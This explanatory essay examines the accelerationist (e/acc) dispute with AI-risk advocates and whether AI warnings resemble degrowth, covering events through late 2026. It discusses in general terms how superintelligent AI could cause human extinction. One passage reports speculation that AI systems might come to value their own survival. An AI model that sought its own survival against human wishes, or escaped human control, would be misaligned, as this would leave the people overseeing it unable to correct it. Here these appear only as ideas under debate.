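# Are warnings about AI risk anti-progress? The accelerationist dispute and the comparison with degrowth

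## What "progress", "degrowth" and "decel" mean, and what the accusation claims

In November 2023, the month OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, the technology writer Packy McCormick described the argument over AI risk as "degrowth vs. growth, or EA vs. e/acc". In *Narrative Tug of War*, an essay in his newsletter Not Boring, he called it the latest round of a very old struggle between people who believe that society should grow and people who don't.

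EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and is a major funder of AI safety work. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its followers want companies to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. McCormick used "EA" as shorthand for everyone who worries about AI risk. One reader of Not Boring replied that "Accelerationists" and "Doomers" would be better names for the two sides, since EA is a larger group. The more neutral term "AI safety advocate" covers anyone who works or campaigns to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including many people who want it built.

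Accelerationists have several insults for their opponents. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the e/acc insult for anyone who wants AI to slow down. A "doomer" is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and the word usually carries contempt. The original Luddites were English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and "Luddite" is now an insult for anyone who opposes a technology. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most doomers first called themselves AI safety advocates, until groups with smaller worries than human extinction took over the name, and some doomers now denounce those groups as Luddites.

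People called "decels" object to the label for different reasons. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* treats it as a way to dismiss questions as illegitimate. In October 2023, a reader of the newsletter Noahpinion (2023) objected more narrowly that "decel" is an odd word for people who warn about worst-case AI risks, since they include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. When US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI in early December 2026, he expected a similar accusation, saying some people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

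### Three senses of "progress"

"Progress" can mean technical progress (the accumulation of knowledge and tools), economic growth (a rise in the output of goods and services, which statisticians measure as gross domestic product, or GDP), or improvement in people's lives. These often go together, which is presumably why people use one word for all three, but one can happen without another. A new nerve gas is technical progress but doesn't make people's lives better. A poor country can lengthen lives by providing clean water even if its economy doesn't grow.

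In *We can prevent progress*, Katja Grace criticizes a claim that AI safety advocates often hear, "we can't prevent progress". The argument is roughly that nobody can stop knowledge and tools from accumulating, and advanced AI is the next such tool, so trying to stop it means standing in the way of progress, which is futile and also rather disgraceful. The premise concerns technical progress, but standing in the way is disgraceful only if "progress" means better lives. Nothing in the argument shows that advanced AI will make lives better, which is what the two sides disagree about. Grace adds that if people build machines that destroy humanity, they will have prevented progress in the ordinary sense of the word.

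Grace also thinks the premise is false, because societies have slowed or nearly halted nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. Her most striking case is the US drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban supports her claim that governments can hold back a technology, but opponents of regulation also like to cite such cases, because if a vaccine would have worked, the delay led to many deaths. A commenter on Grace's post doubted that her examples apply to AI, because stopping superintelligence would need fast global coordination, at a large and visible economic cost, and without the scientific consensus that exists on climate change.

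Someone may deliberately treat the senses of "progress" as one, believing that technology, growth and better lives rise and fall together. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who are critics of e/acc, list among its main arguments the belief that everything good comes from growth. For a person who believes this, an obstacle to AI is an obstacle to growth and therefore to better lives. That inference is valid, but the belief needs defending. Degrowth scholars deny it for rich countries, where they think further growth no longer makes lives much better. AI safety advocates who fear extinction say they are instead disputing whether one kind of technology will make lives better at all.

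People also disagree about how fragile progress is. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* compares effective altruists with the "progress community", a circle of writers and researchers who study and promote scientific and economic advance. One speaker in the dialogue thinks effective altruists see progress as nearly unstoppable, so their efforts might at best gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. The same speaker thinks the progress community sees progress as fragile and in constant need of protection. This difference may explain much of the hostility. If progress is fragile, a ten-year delay might set it back by far more than ten years, so a person who asks for one looks dangerous even if they sincerely want the technology later.

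### Degrowth and post-growth

Degrowth is a movement for planned, democratic reduction of production and resource use in rich countries. It is one form of post-growth, which O'Neill and colleagues define as an umbrella term for visions of sustainability that are critical of GDP growth as a goal in wealthy nations. Post-growth also includes steady-state economics, which aims to keep resource use constant, and Doughnut economics, which aims to meet everyone's basic needs without crossing ecological limits.

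Post-growth scholars give three main reasons for their view. Economic activity is tightly coupled to the use of energy and materials. Extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. And growth rates in wealthy nations have been falling steadily. This last reason could persuade even someone who likes growth, since it suggests that rich countries may have to manage without it.

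Under this definition, degrowth is supposed to be a reduction that voters choose and governments prepare for. People often confuse it with a recession, which is an unplanned fall in output in an economy whose jobs and public budgets depend on growth. Whether any government could achieve a planned reduction is a fair question, but it concerns feasibility rather than the word's meaning. Degrowth targets the economies of rich countries, not the poor, and O'Neill and colleagues stress that billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs.

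Post-growth schools of thought differ on technology. Advocates of Doughnut economics and of the wellbeing economy treat it as a tool for meeting human needs and protecting the environment, while O'Neill and colleagues write that degrowth has "a more conflicted view". Post-growth scholars broadly agree on choosing among technologies. They favour "convivial" ones, roughly those that people can understand and control for themselves, under democratic government. They reject the ideas that technological change is inevitable and that it is always desirable. Some have begun to apply these views to AI.

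People use "degrowth" much more loosely in ordinary political talk. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, in *The billionaires funding degrowth* (2026), applies it to environmental groups that oppose building things, whatever their view of GDP. But environmentalism is not the same as degrowth, and the climate movement is split over growth, as Larsen pointed out in *Green growth vs degrowth is a false choice* (2026). In Resilience's *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (2026), a reviewer who supports degrowth objects that Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, whose book *Abundance* argues for building more, dismiss degrowth without engaging with its ideas at all.

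### AI safety and the range of its demands

AI safety is both a research field and a cause. Its researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to detect when they don't. The most serious worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That worry centres on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. The worry doesn't depend on such a system existing today. O'Neill and colleagues describe one route to superintelligence, in which an AI of roughly human ability begins to improve itself.

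People who agree about the danger can still disagree about policy. A mild option is for companies to slow down voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology and formerly the White House's AI chief, answered "go ahead". He did not mind the two companies slowing themselves down, but he objected to their also asking for regulation and suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own position. So a wish to slow AI does not by itself separate the camps, and who would impose the slowdown matters at least as much.

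Other advocates want laws that require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. By December 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation to slow the most advanced development, and AI safety experts were warning that the legislation would still allow dangerous work to continue. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) contrasts that proposal with a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place. Because AI safety advocates range from people who want a testing rule to people who want a permanent ban, an accusation that is true of some may well not apply to others.

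### Four versions of the accusation

The comparison with degrowth can mean that the two movements share aims, share reasoning, share people and money, or have the same effects. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

McCormick's essay makes a claim about *shared aims*: some people believe that society should grow, others don't, and those who fear AI belong with the second group. A reader of Not Boring answered that the 2023 letter only asked the industry to "tap the brakes", and that neither the letter nor any leading figure in EA had ever mentioned degrowth. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a movement can share another's aim without using its vocabulary. Better evidence would be whether the demands cover one technology or production in general, and whether they lapse once developers meet some safety standard. The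 answer will vary among advocates, since a permanent ban on superintelligence would never lapse. Their views on nuclear power, housing or new medicines would also be relevant, because someone who opposes AI but welcomes the rest is hard to describe as an enemy of growth.

The claim about *shared reasoning* is that warnings about AI repeat an old mistake. The investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have both made similar arguments. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI at the end of a series of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed civilisation. Its closest nineteenth-century parallel is the "coal question", the fear that coal would run out and industrial society would collapse. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves a separate assessment.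 A pattern in how fears spread might explain why people believe a prediction, but it wouldn't show whether the prediction is true. To establish shared reasoning, a critic would have to compare the arguments and find a common premise, so that an error in the argument about coal or overpopulation also weakens the argument about AI.

*Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer open to degrowth, draws such a parallel from the opposite direction. It argues that people call a pause on AI "impossible" for much the same reasons that they call degrowth impossible, and the writer is baffled that effective altruists treat the two debates so differently. If this is right, two movements can face similar arguments even when one has no interest in the other's programme. Grace and the post-growth scholars do both deny that technology is unstoppable, but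 so does anyone in the progress community who thinks progress is fragile, and nobody calls those people decels.

Claims about *shared people and money* are the easiest to check in principle, but also the easiest to exaggerate. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, moves from claiming a shared pattern of prophecy to claiming a shared cast and then a shared remedy, "centralized control over society". Its best example is Bill McKibben, who wrote the early climate book *The End of Nature* and in 2023 signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. His signature shows that one person can hold both worries. Showing that the movements overlap would require counting what share of AI safety's signatories, staff and donors also support degrowth, and comparing that with the share among politically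 active people in general. Since the climate movement is split over growth, a tie to environmentalism does not count as a tie to degrowth without further evidence.

A grant is evidence of who paid whom, but much weaker evidence of what the donor wanted. Yglesias draws on Zack Rosen's analysis of who funds the groups for and against an American jobs and affordability bill that Yglesias considers good for growth. Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund gave $100 million to the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposes the bill, although Bezos himself blames overregulation for the high cost of housing. Rosen does not claim that donors gave money in order to fight the bill, and many of them give through funds that keep their names out of the records. Anyone who tried to infer donors' motives from AI safety grants would have the same problem.

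A critic who argues from *the same effects* can ignore motives altogether, because a ban on building data centres stops construction whatever its supporters' reasons. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how little the possible supporters of such measures agree on. Some fear extinction, and others dismiss that fear as industry hype. Local campaigners talk mostly about water, a problem that some AI safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) proposes a "Limits to AI Act" to protect both humanity and the natural world.

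Settling the question would require an estimate of how much a particular measure reduces output, for how long, and compared with what. One commenter on Grace's post distinguished between forgoing future gains and damaging the economy a society already has. Degrowth would shrink existing production on purpose, whereas a pause on new models might only forgo future gains, and a critic who equates the two has to explain why that difference doesn't matter. The choice of comparison can change the answer completely. O'Neill and colleagues plot scenarios for world GDP per person to 2050 that range from explosive growth to human extinction, so anyone who estimates the growth lost to a pause also has to say how likely they think each of those futures is without one.

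## The accelerationist case and the e/acc dispute with "decels"

Effective accelerationism began among a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript on diyhpl.us, two of them, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, recalled audio chats with five or ten people at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. In May 2022 Beff Jezos announced the new movement in a tweet, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", or unserious post. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history, describes the name as a jab at effective altruism, and "e/acc" likewise mocks the abbreviation EA.

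In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Bayeslord said the group had been too busy to write long defences of its ideas, and that this had helped because critics had less to attack. The lack of longer writing also means that anyone assessing e/acc has to rely on some short notes and a lot of talk.

### What e/acc took from earlier accelerationism

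The word "accelerationist" is much older than the movement. Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia* traces it to Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, in which revolutionaries called Accelerationists try to raise their society to a higher level through technology. In 2010 the theorist Benjamin Noys borrowed the word to describe a group of French philosophers of the 1970s. In a passage that e-flux quotes, Noys interpreted their attitude as "the worse the better", meaning that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, people who want it gone should intensify it.

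The British philosopher Nick Land took this furthest in the 1990s. He saw capitalism as a process with its own direction, which would end in artificial superintelligence and human extinction, and he didn't think anyone should try to prevent it. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses a June 2026 essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who thinks that today's accelerationists have moved a long way from these ideas.

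The e/acc founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They also adopted the phrase "techno-capital machine", which means markets and technology driving each other forward. But they replaced Land's dark tone with optimism. In the 2023 conversation with the founders, Marc Andreessen summarised Land's picture of a machine that has its own goals and has enslaved mankind, then said of capitalism, "It's actually good." Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

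The founders are less reassuring about humans. In their July 2022 statement of doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether future minds run on brains or chips.

### The argument from physics

The *Notes* start from thermodynamics. Living things take in free energy, which is usable energy such as sunlight or food, and turn it into entropy, roughly energy too dispersed to use. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. They treat evolution as a special case, since things that copy themselves capture more energy, and intelligence as a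 faster kind of adaptation that helps living things find resources.

They base the word "exponentially" on a theorem in statistical physics, which in a simple form is:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that a process produces and k is a physical constant. When ΔS is large, the process is enormously more likely than its reverse, which is why eggs break and don't reassemble. But the theorem only compares a process with its reverse. It doesn't rank different futures, because their likelihood also depends on where matter starts and which arrangements it can reach. So the founders' claim about what the universe favours goes well beyond the theorem.

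The founders then extend the argument from living things to economies. They call companies and states "meta-organisms", made up of many people who act together. These compete for resources, and a market sends resources to whichever of them is useful to the rest of civilisation. The founders therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence that no planner can match, because planners have incomplete information and use models simple enough for people to understand.

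The founders explain why competition works by citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs among its members. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow at 1 per cent a year and half at 3 per cent. The faster firms become a larger share of the industry, so the average growth rate rises. If every firm grew at 2 per cent, the average would start the same, but competition could not raise it. The founders object to regulation mainly because they think it makes everyone do the same thing and so removes the differences that improvement depends on.

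Verdon's example in 2023 was the pandemic, when China committed to one national policy while American states tried different ones and learned from each other. Verdon judged the results largely by the damage to the economy, and someone who counted deaths might judge them differently. Fisher's theorem has the same limitation, because "fitness" means success at growing or reproducing, which a company can achieve by selling an addictive product.

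It also assumes that something survives each round of selection. Steve Hsu, a physicist who published an interview with Verdon in July 2026, raised this on behalf of the doomers, who he said would welcome variance as long as the chance of it going very badly wrong for humans was as low as possible. Verdon answered that this isn't possible, because the big innovations also come from the unpredictable extremes. That seems too quick, since governments ban private work on nuclear weapons without stopping people from starting restaurants or designing new batteries. Whether they could restrict the most dangerous AI work as narrowly is a practical question that Fisher's theorem doesn't settle.

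### Many AIs as the safeguard

Verdon does think AI could go badly. He worries most about a large gap in capability, since a company or country far ahead of everyone else could predict and control them. He wants to spread AI widely, through open-source models and competing laboratories, so that nobody gets that far ahead. Bayeslord similarly argued in 2023 that society can adapt if everyone gets the technology gradually. When a company keeps a powerful model to itself, the argument goes, the rest of society doesn't learn to defend against it, and an attacker who builds or steals a similar one finds easy targets.

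This is a serious argument about human misuse of AI, but a weaker reply to people who fear AI systems themselves. A balance of power among many AIs would restrain them from attacking each other, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people weaker than all of them. Verdon answers that capitalism already aligns the interests of individuals with those of corporations, which aren't purely human intelligences either. But corporations need workers and customers, and it isn't clear that advanced AIs would need people in the same way. Verdon also told Hsu that present AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but conceded that this could change.

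The safeguard may not appear by itself, either. Bayeslord said in 2023 that AI would become more centralised over the next couple of years if larger computers kept producing better models. By mid-2026 Verdon was complaining that Anthropic was close to creating a "singleton", a single AI with no rival. He blamed Anthropic's roots in effective altruism rather than the economics of large computers. Under either explanation, competition had not yet produced the balance his argument depends on.

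### From what the universe does to what people should do

Even if all the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people should help the process along, because a description of what tends to happen doesn't establish what people should want. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". The founders say e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but won't, because the universe wills that she die and her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor may know a great deal about nutrient cycles, but that is no reason to let her die.

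Verdon sometimes responds that progress is inevitable and that nobody has the power to stop it, as he told Hsu. In the same interview he described a future in which doomers create a world government and stifle progress, and said he would rather die than let it happen. If nobody can stop progress, he has little reason to worry about such a government, and e/acc has little purpose.

The slogan "accelerate or die" is a stronger argument because it starts from most people's desire to survive. Verdon argues that groups that refuse new technology lose out to groups that adopt it. This is an ordinary practical argument, and it may often be true. But Verdon concedes that there is a trade-off, because whatever changes very quickly loses its connection with what it used to be. Someone who wants humans to survive therefore has reason to adapt, but also to care how fast the change happens and what it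 leads to, since the slogan's promise of survival doesn't apply to people if the winners are machines that have replaced them.

Verdon also prefers captured energy to happiness as a measure of progress, because physicists can measure energy objectively. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. But being objectively measurable doesn't make something valuable. The scale would rank a civilisation that captured half the sun's output far above ours even if it contained no people.

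### The cost of delay

An accelerationist can make a good case without the physics. Andreessen, who called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" in the 2023 conversation, argued from recent history that the main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, which has prevented improvements in human welfare. Slow growth also makes politics nastier, because one group can gain only if another loses.

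Andreessen made the point in its most extreme form in his October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that the death of someone whom a prevented AI would have saved "is a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). The 404 Media headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* goes a little further than the passage, which is about deceleration rather than regulation as such, and so wouldn't apply to a rule that made AI safer without slowing it.

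The word "murder" is hard to defend, since a murderer intends somebody's death and a person who asks for safety tests does not. And if failing to prevent a death is murder, a company that releases a dangerous AI too early could face the same accusation. But the underlying claim doesn't depend on the word, because if AI would save lives, delaying it means that some people die who would otherwise have lived, even though nobody can identify them.

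The disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the risk that AI kills everyone, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, about 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. To save more of the people alive today than would die because of it, the delay would have to lower the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent just a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.07 points.

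Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks a year of safety research would cut that risk by a tenth, should accept the delay even on the generous assumption. E/acc's followers mostly think the risk is negligible, so they see no benefit to offset the deaths a delay would cause. Someone could also think the risk is large but side with the accelerationists because they doubt that waiting would reduce it. Long delays are harder to justify than short ones, since a ten-year delay would lead to ten times as many deaths as a one-year delay. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and people who give weight to those generations will accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

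Mother Jones objects that child mortality, homelessness and many other problems already have solutions that work, and that advice from an AI won't change the minds of lawmakers and voters who won't pay for them now. This is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates of how many deaths AI would prevent, but it has less force for cancers and other diseases that no one yet knows how to cure.

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as a precedent. When the founders debated AI safety with the AI commentator Nathan Labenz on the podcast Moment of Zen, one topic was whether society will "botch AI like we botched nuclear". Per unit of electricity, air pollution from coal kills far more people than nuclear power does, even counting nuclear accidents. So where fear of reactors kept coal plants running, caution caused deaths that newspapers wouldn't report as a disaster. The American ban on strep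 A vaccine trials may have caused such deaths too.

These cases show that regulators can easily overlook the people harmed by caution. They are weaker evidence about whether caution is wrong for AI, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world intact, and engineers can learn from it. People who warn of extinction think there might be no second chance with AI. So an AI safety advocate can believe, without contradiction, that the world should have built many more reactors.

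### Who would control AI?

Accelerationists also object that slowing AI would require a dangerous amount of power. Bayeslord traced this worry to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Bayeslord summarised Bostrom's remedy as worldwide surveillance with predictive policing and a world government. Bostrom is more tentative, and mainly asks what it would take to stabilise a world with such technologies. But Bayeslord saw wealthy people who were afraid of AI gain political influence, and didn't want to live in a "panopticon", a society where the authorities can watch everyone.

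Hsu argued that a ban on advanced AI would have to cover the whole world, because if every other country stopped building it and Singapore continued, Singapore would win. Some authority would have to enforce the ban, and whoever ran it would decide what kinds of AI exist and could control everybody else. Verdon added that such an office would attract people who want power for its own sake. He thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei is probably a good person, but that this is no protection because somebody worse could take over the company.

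This is probably e/acc's best argument, and people with no interest in thermodynamics can share it. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a programme of accelerating defensive and decentralised technology, starts from a similar fear of concentrated power. The argument is strongest against a permanent global ban with intrusive enforcement and much weaker against a law that makes a few large companies test their models. Hsu also assumes that only a world government could hold every country to an agreement. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without one, though imperfectly, but a single failure might matter more with superintelligence than it has with nuclear weapons.

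### How "decel" spread

Verdon wanted e/acc to lift people's mood and to spread as easily as the message of AI doom. In the 2023 conversation, he said that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading about AI doom, and that he had heard of suicides. He called the doom message a "decel psyop", meaning a campaign of psychological manipulation.

In the same conversation, Verdon said decels want to slow down because they don't build anything and would rather decide how to slice up a limited pie than let it grow beyond their control. He also drew the comparison with degrowth, saying that the old political fight had been between left and right, and that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". The New Atlantis cites an informal Twitter poll in which accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, which fits his claim that the movement initially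 cut across that division.

The theory needs evidence about motives, and Verdon has since softened it. When Hsu said in 2026 that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed but was suspicious of "their bosses". The founders don't object to all safety work. Bayeslord wrote that they valued "reliability engineering" and wanted only the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry to lose. That distinction makes it hard to classify an engineer who makes AI systems more reliable and also favours a testing law.

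In practice people used "decel" much more broadly. The New Atlantis suggests that the typical decel is a comfortable employee of a big technology company who prefers promotions to building something new. After Andreessen's manifesto, the reviewer at 404 Media expected to be called a "decel" despite liking technologies such as hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch. The reviewer argued that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since most critics want a say in how companies use technology and don't want to get rid of it. The manifesto invites this broad usage by listing existential risk and de-growth together among the ideas it calls enemies.

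### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Accelerationists quickly blamed people worried about AI risk. Andreessen reposted a thread originating with the founder Matt Parlmer, who told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot with a "ridiculous stunt" and would now be unwelcome in polite company. The Beff Jezos account replied, "This was always their plan", and added, "Infiltrate. Subvert." Fortune (2023) collected these reactions within two days of the dismissal, when outsiders knew very little about the board's reasons.

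The board had said Altman was not "consistently candid" with it, and its announcement didn't mention AI risk. Some of its members had links to effective altruism, so the suspicion wasn't absurd, but the posts were evidence of what accelerationists already believed, not of why the board acted. Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists, since he had told the US Senate that spring that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems.

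The story of two armies was also misleading about how much the movements disagreed. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White observed that effective altruists often want AI development to go more slowly but still push for it. On that account, the two movements mostly disagreed about speed and precautions. Altman was back within days, but by then many people had heard of e/acc for the first time, as one side of a war.

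### Verdon against Leahy

Early in 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company and favoured much stricter limits on AI than most people in the field. Leahy spent most of the first two hours questioning Verdon about his beliefs, and the two agreed on more than their followers might have expected. Leahy remarked that they had similar views of how the world works.

Leahy mainly pressed Verdon on his most sweeping claims. At one point Verdon admitted that energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. That matters for the argument from physics, because he then has to say what should happen when growth conflicts with his other values. Both men complained repeatedly of "bait and switch", and Verdon did tend to move between a modest claim and a much stronger one. In e/acc's writings, the modest claim is that markets often adapt better than planners, which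 many economists would accept, and the strong claim is that the universe favors acceleration.

Verdon asked Leahy how anyone could control AI without creating something worse, and Leahy did not have a complete answer. Leahy argued that every society has to limit competition, and that states ultimately back those limits with force. Verdon warned him during the debate that this was unwise to say, though he didn't seem alarmed. He later accused Leahy on Twitter of grandstanding and calling for violence. But Leahy had described how all laws work, including the property laws that Verdon's markets depend on.

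Verdon and Leahy's underlying disagreement was about who should set the limits, and how early. Verdon trusts competition to expose and correct mistakes, while Leahy fears that the first serious mistake with superintelligence might leave no chance to correct it.

### Where e/acc stands in 2026

Some writers on AI safety forums now describe e/acc as dead or nearly so. One essayist reports that it hardly comes up any more on Twitter or popular technology podcasts, and thinks it lost its point when AI became ordinary, because believing in AI no longer set anybody apart. Another writer doubts that e/acc was ever much of a movement. The three or so accelerationists this writer had met all held unusual views of their own, and journalists may have kept e/acc prominent because they needed somebody colourful to oppose AI safety.

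Most of these people dislike e/acc, so they aren't neutral judges of how well it is doing. But Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the New Atlantis history, told Marketplace after the 2024 election that the label had "probably peaked last year". She thought it had given way to a much broader confidence across the technology industry. If so, the label may have declined because the attitude behind it spread.

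Nobody seems to know how many adherents e/acc had, and Asparouhova also found it hard to say. Studio Dirt reported that Beff Jezos had 67,100 Twitter followers in December 2023, but that count includes critics, journalists and people who enjoyed the jokes, and it leaves out people who agreed with him but didn't follow the account. A few supporters were rich and well connected, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, so the movement's influence didn't depend only on how many adherents it had.

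Verdon told Hsu that he looked forward to "scaling further the movement" and to putting its ideas into peer-reviewed papers. He also said that every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab" when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area a little over three years earlier, and that founders in the city now lean towards e/acc.

Accelerationists gained influence in Washington. When Donald Trump signed an AI Action Plan in July 2025, at an event co-hosted by a technology podcast, Fortune (2025) called the day a "victory lap" for them. But 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued, according to a one-line summary on the news aggregator Techmeme, that Trump had caused a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. A "decel" here is someone whose policies slow technology down, whatever he thinks about the dangers of AI. That use of the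 word is fair if only effects matter, but the e/acc founders invented it for a very different group of people.

In 2026 the description began to fit Trump's AI policy too. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described accelerationists' influence as declining, while the National Security Agency was using a new AI model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing system for advanced AI but didn't want to admit it. "Decel president" still overstates the case, because Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the controls on Fable lasted only a few weeks.

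Verdon, who supports the administration, blamed Anthropic for the affair. He told Hsu that people who concentrate AI power in one company shouldn't be surprised when the state takes control of it, and that the problem wouldn't have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had had equally powerful models. This fits his theory about concentrated power. But an administration he regarded as friendly had restricted an AI company more directly than the testing laws accelerationists oppose would have.

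Accelerationists' political position weakened further in November 2026, when Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Tan, Griffith and Schleifer report in *Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep* that Democratic candidates had campaigned against technology billionaires and data centres and appealed to voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Some of the winners promised to challenge the executives who had argued for unregulated AI at a White House lunch with Trump in September.

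## The case that AI warnings continue an anti-growth tradition

Some people with no interest in e/acc share its belief that warnings about AI are the latest stage of an old campaign against growth. Andreessen (2023) put this more bluntly than most in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life had gone on for six decades under various names. His list of twelve names begins with "existential risk" and ends with "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". It also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", which is what online platforms call their work against fraud and abuse.

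Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and that many of the ideas derive from Communism. The six-decade campaign he describes would have begun around 1963. He doesn't say what started it, but he may have had in mind *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which helped start the modern environmental movement. Later he treats "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as a single enemy and calls it a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people, less energy and more suffering.

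In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen supplies most of an argument that slowing AI is anti-growth. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, and the use of natural resources has "sharp limits", a premise that degrowth scholars would accept. That leaves technology as the only lasting source of growth, and Andreessen thinks intelligence drives technology. On this reasoning, anyone who slows AI also slows growth in rich economies, whatever their reasons.

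This is a reasonable argument about effects, but it doesn't show that the twelve items on the list belong to one campaign. Insurance companies, for example, manage risk to stay in business, and presumably most of their managers have never wanted a smaller population.

The precautionary principle is the best candidate for an idea that environmentalists and AI safety advocates share. In its mild form, people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. In its strong form, an innovator has to prove that a new product is safe. Andreessen writes that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, and that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. The claim about its inventors is doubtful, since historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, which dealt with air pollution among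 other things.

A defender of Andreessen on the Progress Forum quoted the science writer Matt Ridley, who objects that the European Union's version of the precautionary principle counts the hazards of a new technology but not its likely benefits, and so protects dangerous old technologies from safer new ones. Another reader replied that nobody could call the principle simply bad unless they were sure that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters were impossible. The defender answered that everyone supports precautions that do more good than harm, but that the principle has turned into a bias towards doing nothing.

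If Ridley's objection is right, it applies to only some AI safety advocates. Someone who demands proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence is using the strong form of the principle. Someone who supports a delay after estimating the risk of extinction and how many lives would be lost to the delay is weighing hazards against benefits, as Ridley wants people to do, even if their estimates are wrong.

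### An award for "alarmists"

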